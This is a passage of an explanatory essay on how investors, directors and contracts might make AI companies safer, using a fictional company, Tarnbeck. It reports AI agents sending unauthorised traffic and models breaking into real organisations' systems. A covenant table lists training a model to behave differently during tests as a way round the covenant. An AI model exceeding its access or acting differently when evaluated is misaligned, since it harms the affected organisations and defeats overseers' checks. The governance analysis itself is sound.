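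The fund might also have had no say in the launch. Google has almost no votes at Anthropic, but it would owe money for an accident there under the pro rata rule. LoPucki would instead make people liable if they controlled the company when it did wrong, whether or not they owned shares. That rule would cover Elon Musk at SpaceX but probably not a fund with 5 percent of Tarnbeck. Most cases would also need only one lawsuit. But a court would have to work out who was in control, which could be difficult if a founder had the votes and a cloud firm had the computers.

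Even pro rata liability might not persuade a fund to choose caution if it stands to gain a lot from speed. In the earlier example of a fast launch, the fund would have preferred caution only if it had to bear at least 16 percent of the harm. Under pro rata liability, an investor with 5 percent of the company would bear at most 5 percent.

### What must directors know about safety?

Delaware directors have to make a good-faith effort to find out about serious problems at their company. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out this duty in 1996, in a case about the health-care company Caremark. Directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting such problems, or if they have one and deliberately ignore its warnings.

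For many years shareholders nearly always lost such cases. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries to go ahead, though it didn't find them liable. The company's ice cream had caused a deadly outbreak of listeria. Its board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule that managers had to report problems. The court stressed that food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream.

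A company that sells only AI models could be in a similar position. If Tarnbeck's board never asks about safety and its chief executive hides the request for a delay, a shareholder could argue that the directors ignored the company's most important risk. The directors have a good defence if the board gets monthly safety reports and the chief executive falsifies one. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup, which would make it harder for directors to stay uninformed.

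The duty requires directors to be informed, but it doesn't require them to be cautious. Suppose Tarnbeck's directors hear the safety team's warning, discuss it for three hours and launch the model anyway. A court would apply the business judgment rule, under which courts rarely overturn a decision by informed directors who have no conflict of interest. Directors lose that protection if they knowingly break the law to make money, so a law that required safety tests would give shareholders a stronger case.

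The same rule protects directors who delay a launch because they think an accident would hurt the business. Weiss explains that a shareholder who objected would have to show bad faith, or a decision so irrational that it wasted the company's money. A startup can also ask new investors to promise not to sue over its safety decisions, although courts check that such promises are narrow and reasonable. Such a promise doesn't protect a director who deliberately sacrifices shareholders' money.

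An important exception applies when an ordinary company is sold for cash. The directors generally have to look for the best price, because shareholders will have no long-term stake left to protect. If a careful buyer offers $900 million for Tarnbeck and a reckless one offers $1 billion, the directors may not be free to choose the careful buyer.

Shareholders rarely sue startup directors over everyday product decisions. Weiss thinks the main reason is reputation, since founders avoid investors who have sued other founders. The disputes that reach court are usually about financing or a sale, as at Juul, where shareholders challenged the company's rescue.

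Shareholders bring oversight cases on behalf of the company, so if they win, the directors or their insurer normally pay the damages to the company rather than to the shareholders. If Tarnbeck is bankrupt, that money could go to the hospitals and other creditors.

### When an investor's director has two loyalties

The partner on Tarnbeck's board owes duties to both Tarnbeck and his fund. Such duties can conflict, a problem the Delaware Court of Chancery examined in *Trados* (2013). Trados, a software company, was sold for $60 million. Its managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, and the preferred shareholders received the other $52.2 million. The common shareholders got nothing, and one of them sued.

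The court found that most of the directors, including those appointed by venture investors, had conflicts of interest. The investors wanted to sell and put their time into better companies, while the common shareholders had nothing to lose by waiting. The directors therefore had to prove the deal was fair. They had paid little attention to the common shareholders, but they still won because the court concluded the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale.

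Suppose Tarnbeck's investors want to sell the company quickly because they have learned that its model is dangerous. The founders could use the *Trados* reasoning to argue that the investors' directors favoured their own funds. But that reasoning would be hard to use against an early launch that could raise the value of everyone's shares, because the investors and founders would have the same financial interest. People outside the company couldn't use the reasoning at all.

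Directors of a public benefit corporation have to consider outsiders' interests, but outsiders can't enforce that duty. Only shareholders can, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A $2 million stake would be tiny at a company the size of Anthropic. Winning would be much harder than meeting the threshold. According to Weiss, an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. He also notes that there are no reported lawsuits of this kind in Delaware.

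### Who pays if a director is sued?

Directors appointed by investors seldom have to pay with their own money. Startups usually promise to cover their directors' legal costs and buy insurance for claims the company can't or won't pay. Under Delaware law, a company can't cover a director who acted in bad faith, and in a lawsuit brought on the company's behalf, it can generally cover legal fees but not damages.

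The promise is also worth little if the company goes bankrupt, and bankruptcy is most likely after a disaster. The partner at Tarnbeck would then depend on the insurer and on his fund, which has usually promised to protect him too. If a lawsuit costs $30 million and Tarnbeck's policy pays $20 million, the fund pays the other $10 million, using money from the pension funds and endowments that invested in it.

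An insurer can exclude AI-related claims from the policy. The exclusion might affect only a few unusual cases at an ordinary retailer, but it could remove almost all of Tarnbeck's cover, since nearly everything the company does involves AI. The fund would then have to pay the full $30 million or leave its partner to pay it, so the policy's wording would be worth checking before the partner joined the board.

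### Misleading shareholders after a listing

Once an AI company lists its shares, many more people can sue it for misleading them. If its prospectus contains an important false statement, people who bought shares in the offering can recover money from the company even if it made an honest mistake. They can also sue the directors, who have to show that they investigated properly. Rule 10b-5 covers false statements made at other times, including before a listing, but requires proof that someone acted knowingly or recklessly. Weiss warns that a company could commit securities fraud by misrepresenting how it balances safety against profit.

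Suppose Tarnbeck sells 100 million shares at $50 each. It states in its prospectus that it never releases a model that has failed a safety test, but it released one the previous spring. When investors learn of the release, the share price falls to $35. The buyers could claim up to $15 a share, or $1.5 billion in total, none of which would go to the people harmed by the model.

Tarnbeck could have avoided the claim by testing its models properly, or by admitting in the prospectus that it sometimes releases models that fail. It could also have made a claim too vague to be false. Courts are unlikely to treat a promise to "take safety seriously" as misleading, but a claim that a particular model passed a particular test is easy to check. The law therefore discourages lies about safety, though it may also discourage companies from publishing anything specific.

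After an AI company goes public, confidential information can also keep an investor from selling its shares. If a fund's partner learns in a board meeting that a model is dangerous, the fund generally can't sell until the public knows too. A fund without a board seat is less likely to learn such secrets and can sell whenever it likes.

### Does liability make investors more careful?

Liability can give investors a reason to watch a company more closely or to stay away from its board, depending on whether they can avoid liability by knowing less. The table applies three rules to the fund that owns 5 percent of Tarnbeck, assuming the fund doesn't control the company.

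| The fund's position | Current law | Pro rata liability | LoPucki's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no seat and knows nothing | Loses $100 million | Owes another $400 million | Loses $100 million |
| Its partner is a director but never asks about safety | Shareholders may sue him for poor oversight | The fund owes another $400 million, and he may face the same lawsuit | Same as current law |
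| Its partner knows of the danger and helps to hide it | Victims may sue him, and possibly the fund | The fund owes another $400 million, and victims may still sue | Same as current law |

Under *Marchand*, a director who stays uninformed risks liability, so current law gives him a reason to ask questions once he has joined the board. But the fund can avoid that risk by not taking a seat. Under pro rata liability, it would owe the $400 million with or without a seat, so it would have a stronger reason to take one and try to prevent the accident.

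The fund would also weigh the value of the seat against the risk of a lawsuit. Suppose having a director lowers the chance of losing its $100 million by one percentage point, which is worth $1 million, but creates a 5 percent chance of the $30 million lawsuit. If insurance pays $20 million, the lawsuit costs the fund $500,000 on average, so keeping the seat is worthwhile. If the policy excludes AI, the average cost rises to $1.5 million and the fund is better off giving up the seat. The exclusion could therefore lead the fund to withdraw a director who might have stopped the launch.

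There is little evidence so far that fear of lawsuits has driven investors off AI boards. To attract founders, Founders Fund and DST gave up some of their power over startups long before anyone sued an AI company over a dangerous model.

Strategic investors can't avoid learning about a model's flaws as easily as venture funds can. A cloud firm's engineers may discover a flaw while running the model, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. If the firm says nothing and keeps selling access, victims could use its silence as evidence against it. The firm can reduce that risk by telling the developer promptly and refusing to sell access until the flaw is fixed. A small venture fund that hears about the same flaw may have no power to withhold the model, so it might prefer not to know.

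## Could investment contracts be written to make AI companies safer?

An investment contract could require an AI company to hold back a model that failed a stated safety test. This requirement would be hard to enforce because the investors who could sue usually gain from an early launch. It would work better if an outsider decided whether the model had passed and the investors couldn't easily waive the result. Venture firms' public pledges about responsible AI are much vaguer than such a requirement. Backers who worried about AI have gained a voice at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but there is no sign that any of them could stop a release alone.

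### What an investor could ask for

A covenant is a contractual promise to do or not do something. The table applies a safety covenant and four other tools to Tarnbeck, the fictional AI company.

| Tool | What it could do at Tarnbeck | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety covenant | Forbid the release of a model that fails a stated test | Investors may waive it |
| Release veto | Let investors block a model that failed the test | Investors may choose not to use it |
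| Money released on safety milestones | Hold back $30 million until a test is complete | Tarnbeck may pick an easy test |
| Incident reports | Tell investors within three days that a model has entered someone's computers | Knowing about a danger doesn't let investors stop it |
| Board safety committee | Put experts among the directors | The other directors can outvote them |

Tying investment to safety milestones can backfire. Suppose an investor agrees to pay Tarnbeck $30 million only if its new model passes a hacking test. If the model fails, Tarnbeck doesn't get money it may need to fix the flaw, and it might rush out another product to raise cash. The investor could avoid this by paying when an outside laboratory reports the test result, whether or not the model passed.

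Standard information rights cover a company's finances, so an investor who wanted incident reports would have to ask for them and word the request carefully. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A duty to report any unauthorised access would have applied in May, but a duty to report "serious incidents" might not have, because nobody yet thought the traffic was serious.

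An investor might also want the right to make a company search its old records. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require the safety committee. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies, and suggest that the NVCA could publish a list of candidates. The committee would monitor new risks, recommend a compliance plan to the board and order regular audits.

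If the independent director on Tarnbeck's five-member board were a safety expert, the law would require two more experts, making seven directors. The two founders and two investors could outvote the experts four to three and launch a model they all wanted. But if the founders and investors disagreed about something else, such as the price of a sale, the safety experts would decide the vote.

Fan and Nguyen's proposal doesn't give the committee power to halt a release, as OpenAI's nonprofit committee can. Investors could ask for that power in Tarnbeck's charter without waiting for a new law.

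### A safety covenant for Tarnbeck

Here is one covenant that Tarnbeck's investors might negotiate, with the ways Tarnbeck might get round it.

| Part | Terms | How Tarnbeck might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model fails if it breaks into more than 2 of 20 simulated company networks | Call a new model an update of one that passed |
| Evidence | An outside laboratory tests the exact version due for release and sends the result to all directors and investors | Train the model to behave differently during tests |
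| Decider | The laboratory decides whether the model passed | Hire a laboratory that wants repeat business |
| Remedy | Tarnbeck can't release the model for 90 days, or afterwards until it passes | Publish the weights before a court can act |

Tarnbeck could also keep retaking the test. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of breaking into each network. It will break into four of the 20 on average, but it has a 21 percent chance of passing by luck. If Tarnbeck can take the test three times and count only the best result, that chance rises to 50 percent. The covenant should therefore allow a retest only after Tarnbeck has changed the model, and it should count every result.

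The laboratory also needs protection, because it would have a reason to be lenient if Tarnbeck could dismiss it after a bad result. The investors could put three years of the laboratory's fees into a separate account when they sign, and require Tarnbeck to get consent from both them and an independent director before changing laboratories.

Ordinary damages would be a weak remedy, because if breaking the promise raised Tarnbeck's value, the investors would have no loss to recover. They would need a court order to stop the launch or take the model offline. Tarnbeck could promise the laboratory 14 days' notice of every release, so that a dispute could reach a judge before the model reached the public. The covenant would also have to cover any cloud firm with a licence to Tarnbeck's technology, because otherwise that firm could launch the model itself.

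### Would the investors enforce it?

Many investors wouldn't insist on delaying a launch. In the earlier example, the fund expected a fast launch to gain it an extra 80 cents for every dollar it had invested, so a fund with $100 million in Tarnbeck would give up $80 million on average by insisting on the delay. It might still insist if it expected an accident to lead to a ban that ruined its other AI companies.

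The investors could make the covenant harder to waive. If a waiver needs the consent of 90 percent of the preferred stock, a safety-minded fund with 15 percent can block it. But if Tarnbeck later doubles the number of preferred shares and the fund buys none, the fund's stake falls to 7.5 percent and it can no longer block a waiver on its own.

Another solution is to let a charity or a university enforce the covenant and veto any change to it. The enforcer would own no shares, so it wouldn't profit from an early launch. New investors could still refuse to fund Tarnbeck unless the covenant was removed, much as OpenAI's 2024 investors reportedly made their money conditional on removing the profit cap. The enforcer would then face the same choice as the controller in Weiss's bargaining model, who may give up a safety feature to keep a useful company alive.

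A covenant could do some good even if the investors would waive it. Tarnbeck would have to tell them about the failed test and ask for permission, and their answer would be on record. An investor who signed a waiver the week before an attack on a hospital couldn't later claim not to have been told about the danger.

### What venture firms have promised

In October 2023 the American government announced a voluntary agreement with leading venture firms to encourage startups to develop AI responsibly (Confino, *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*, 2023). The nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs published the commitments that November, and 35 investors signed (Axios, *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups*, 2023). The signatories included General Catalyst, Felicis and Lux Capital (GovTech, *Tech leaders release AI safety principles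 with federal backing*).

The commitments encourage startups to set up internal oversight of AI, be open about how they build it, forecast its risks and benefits, test it and keep improving it. The accompanying protocol gives founders and investors more practical guidance, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture coalition commitments encourage responsible AI development in absence of regulatory guidance*.

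A founder who wants to test a model can use such a guide. But an investor could sign a general commitment to testing and still fund a company that launched a model that had failed the test. It isn't clear whether the 2023 commitments ever led a signatory to turn down a company or delay a product.

Another published pledge, Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, also covers the period after the money is paid. It asks investors to consider a technology's effect on free societies throughout the investment and to insist on vigorous monitoring. It also commits them to seeking the highest possible return, so an investor would still have to decide what to do if monitoring revealed a danger that was profitable to ignore.

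Audits suggest that few venture firms had a public policy of making even basic human-rights checks before investing. Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre examined two startup accelerators and the ten venture funds that had invested most in generative AI. Only one of the 12 said it checked for human-rights problems before investing, according to Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023). Three publicly committed to considering responsible technology. An earlier Amnesty survey of 53 firms found one that "potentially" met international standards for such checks (Vice's *Venture Capitalists Don’t Care About Human Rights Abuses, Amnesty Report Shows*).

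For Amnesty International USA's *Silicon Shadows*, researchers read each firm's public policies and then wrote to its lawyers or senior partners. This method could miss a firm that examined startups carefully but didn't publicise it, or give credit to a firm with a good policy that nobody followed. Human-rights checks cover harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, so a firm could do them well without asking whether a model can break into a hospital's computers.

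The pension funds and endowments that supply venture firms' money could demand better checks. But university investment offices often fail to check venture funds' human-rights records, according to an Amnesty report listed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Silicon Shadows*.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit, so the grant bought no shares. But Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and another director oversaw its work on safety and governance.

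Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work its money paid for, according to its *OpenAI General Support* (2017). Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on keeping AI under human control. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did.

That is hard to answer. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, an unnamed commenter who had consulted Karnofsky and checked old messages wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter gave no example of a decision Karnofsky had changed, and wasn't sure what could legally be made public.

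Critics thought Open Philanthropy paid a high price for its seat on OpenAI's board. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI also gained the endorsement of a safety-minded funder, which it could value more than the money.

The grant may also have sped OpenAI up. The unnamed commenter thought OpenAI would certainly have started without it, but would have had to raise money and create its for-profit arm sooner. Another commenter modeled OpenAI's research as a series of attempts, each costing $1 million and having a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough. If OpenAI had $100 million from other sources, another $30 million would raise its chance of at least one breakthrough from 63 to 73 percent. If it had $300 million, the chance would rise only from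 95 to 96 percent.

Karnofsky's personal ties ended the arrangement. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. Fan and Nguyen report that Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because Daniela, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. He was gone before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and before the board dismissed Altman. An investor who wants lasting influence should make sure it can name a successor.

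### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn invested in AI companies because he thought AI was dangerous. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014, though his fund owned only about 1 percent of it. He later led Anthropic's first large round but didn't take a board seat, and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy.

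Tallinn told Semafor that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). By 2023 he thought the plan had failed. Anthropic and other companies he had funded hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer he had seen, and said it had delayed its chatbot Claude to deal with safety concerns. But he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems.

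The host of the podcast Manifold asked Tallinn whether he had visited Anthropic and told Dario Amodei to stop. Tallinn replied that he didn't try because "that wouldn't work". He said he invested to have a voice, but always as a small investor so that he wouldn't speed companies up. That is a little hard to reconcile with leading a $124 million round. He defends his investing by saying that well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, and that he spends his profits on AI safety.

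If he is right about the founders, his money did little harm but also gave him little power. Suppose a safety-minded fund puts $30 million into Tarnbeck, and other investors would otherwise have supplied $24 million of it. The fund adds only $6 million to Tarnbeck's budget, so the chief executive has little reason to listen to it. If nobody else would have invested, the fund would have much more influence, but it would be adding the full $30 million towards building AI faster.

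A covenant partly solves this problem, because a promise Tarnbeck makes while it is short of money can still bind it when it is rich. Open Philanthropy's account of its grant mentions a board seat and a role in overseeing safety, but no right to stop a project. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn got to see what AI companies were doing and argue with their leaders. That may have been worth having, but it was probably a poor return on the money as a way to restrain the companies.

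### Naming who can say no

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses the most advanced AI should publicly answer three questions. Who inside the organisation can reject a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

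They want each answer to contain four things, which the table applies to Tarnbeck.

| What the answer needs | Too vague | Good enough |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | The leadership team oversees releases | The head of safety, whom Tarnbeck names, can stop a release |
| A date | The policy will start soon | She has had this power since 3 March |
| A number | Staff often raise concerns | Staff challenged 9 of 40 decisions, and 3 changed |
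| A stop that someone has used or tested | She could stop a release if necessary | Outsiders watched a test on 9 June, or nobody has used or tested it yet |

Companies would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose one Tarnbeck model took 120 days to build and 40 to check, and the next took 80 days to build and 60 to check. That would be a warning that checking was falling behind. The figures wouldn't show that either model was safe, since a long review can still be done badly.

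Publishing these answers is meant to be the first step, which a company can take without waiting for its rivals. Later, a contract would let an outside supervisor halt certain actions, and eventually a law would make the arrangement last. Investors would ask companies the three questions, publish a list of those that hadn't answered, and vote accordingly.

Publication would cost little and could be revealing. At SpaceX, an honest answer might be that Elon Musk can stop a release and nobody can overrule him. But publishing that answer wouldn't give anyone else the power to stop a release. Investors without votes couldn't do much about a bad answer either if other funds were eager to replace them.

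Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract won't bind companies that don't want to sign it, and that their examples from banking, aviation and other fields don't prove the plan would work for AI. Three of the researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies adopted the plan.

### The main objections

These tools are harder for small companies to afford. If an outside test costs $2 million, that is six days' spending for a company that spends $10 million a month, but two-thirds of the cash of a startup with $3 million in the bank. Fan and Nguyen accept that their committee would burden startups, but think the danger justifies it. A covenant could instead apply only to models above a stated level of computing power, so a company making tutoring software wouldn't need to test for hacking.

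Competition between investors is a bigger problem. A founder with three offers can reject the one that contains a safety covenant. Weiss warns that unusual company structures may make it harder to attract the money and talent that responsible AI development needs, and an unusual covenant could do the same. An investor can try to offset the covenant by paying more for the shares. The NVCA could also add an optional covenant to its model documents, which would make the term look less unusual and save lawyers from drafting it each time.

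Some founders might want the covenant. A cautious chief executive could use it to resist later investors who pressed for speed, and it could help her hire researchers who cared about safety. She would be giving up control in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, one of the examples Rosenbacke and colleagues use.

Many investors also lack the expertise to judge a model. Weiss points out that outsiders who care about safety may make worse decisions than insiders because they know less about the product. An outside laboratory solves part of this problem, since the investors only have to read its result, but somebody still has to choose the test. A model that passes a hacking test might still help a criminal make a poison, and a test written in 2026 might miss whatever is most dangerous in 2029. The covenant would need a way to add tests without Tarnbeck's agreement.

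Competition law limits what investors can do together. One fund that negotiates a safety test with one company is unlikely to have a problem. Rival funds that agree not to fund companies without the test take a greater legal risk, because a court might treat their agreement as a boycott. The risk is greater still for rival AI companies that use a shared investor to coordinate their release dates, since customers could lose the benefits of competition.

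This matters for the contract proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, because its powers to stop training and releases would take effect only after a set number of AI companies had signed. That condition protects the first company to sign from falling behind the others, but it also makes the contract an agreement between competitors. The companies would be wise to consult the competition authorities before signing, or to ask lawmakers for a clear exemption.
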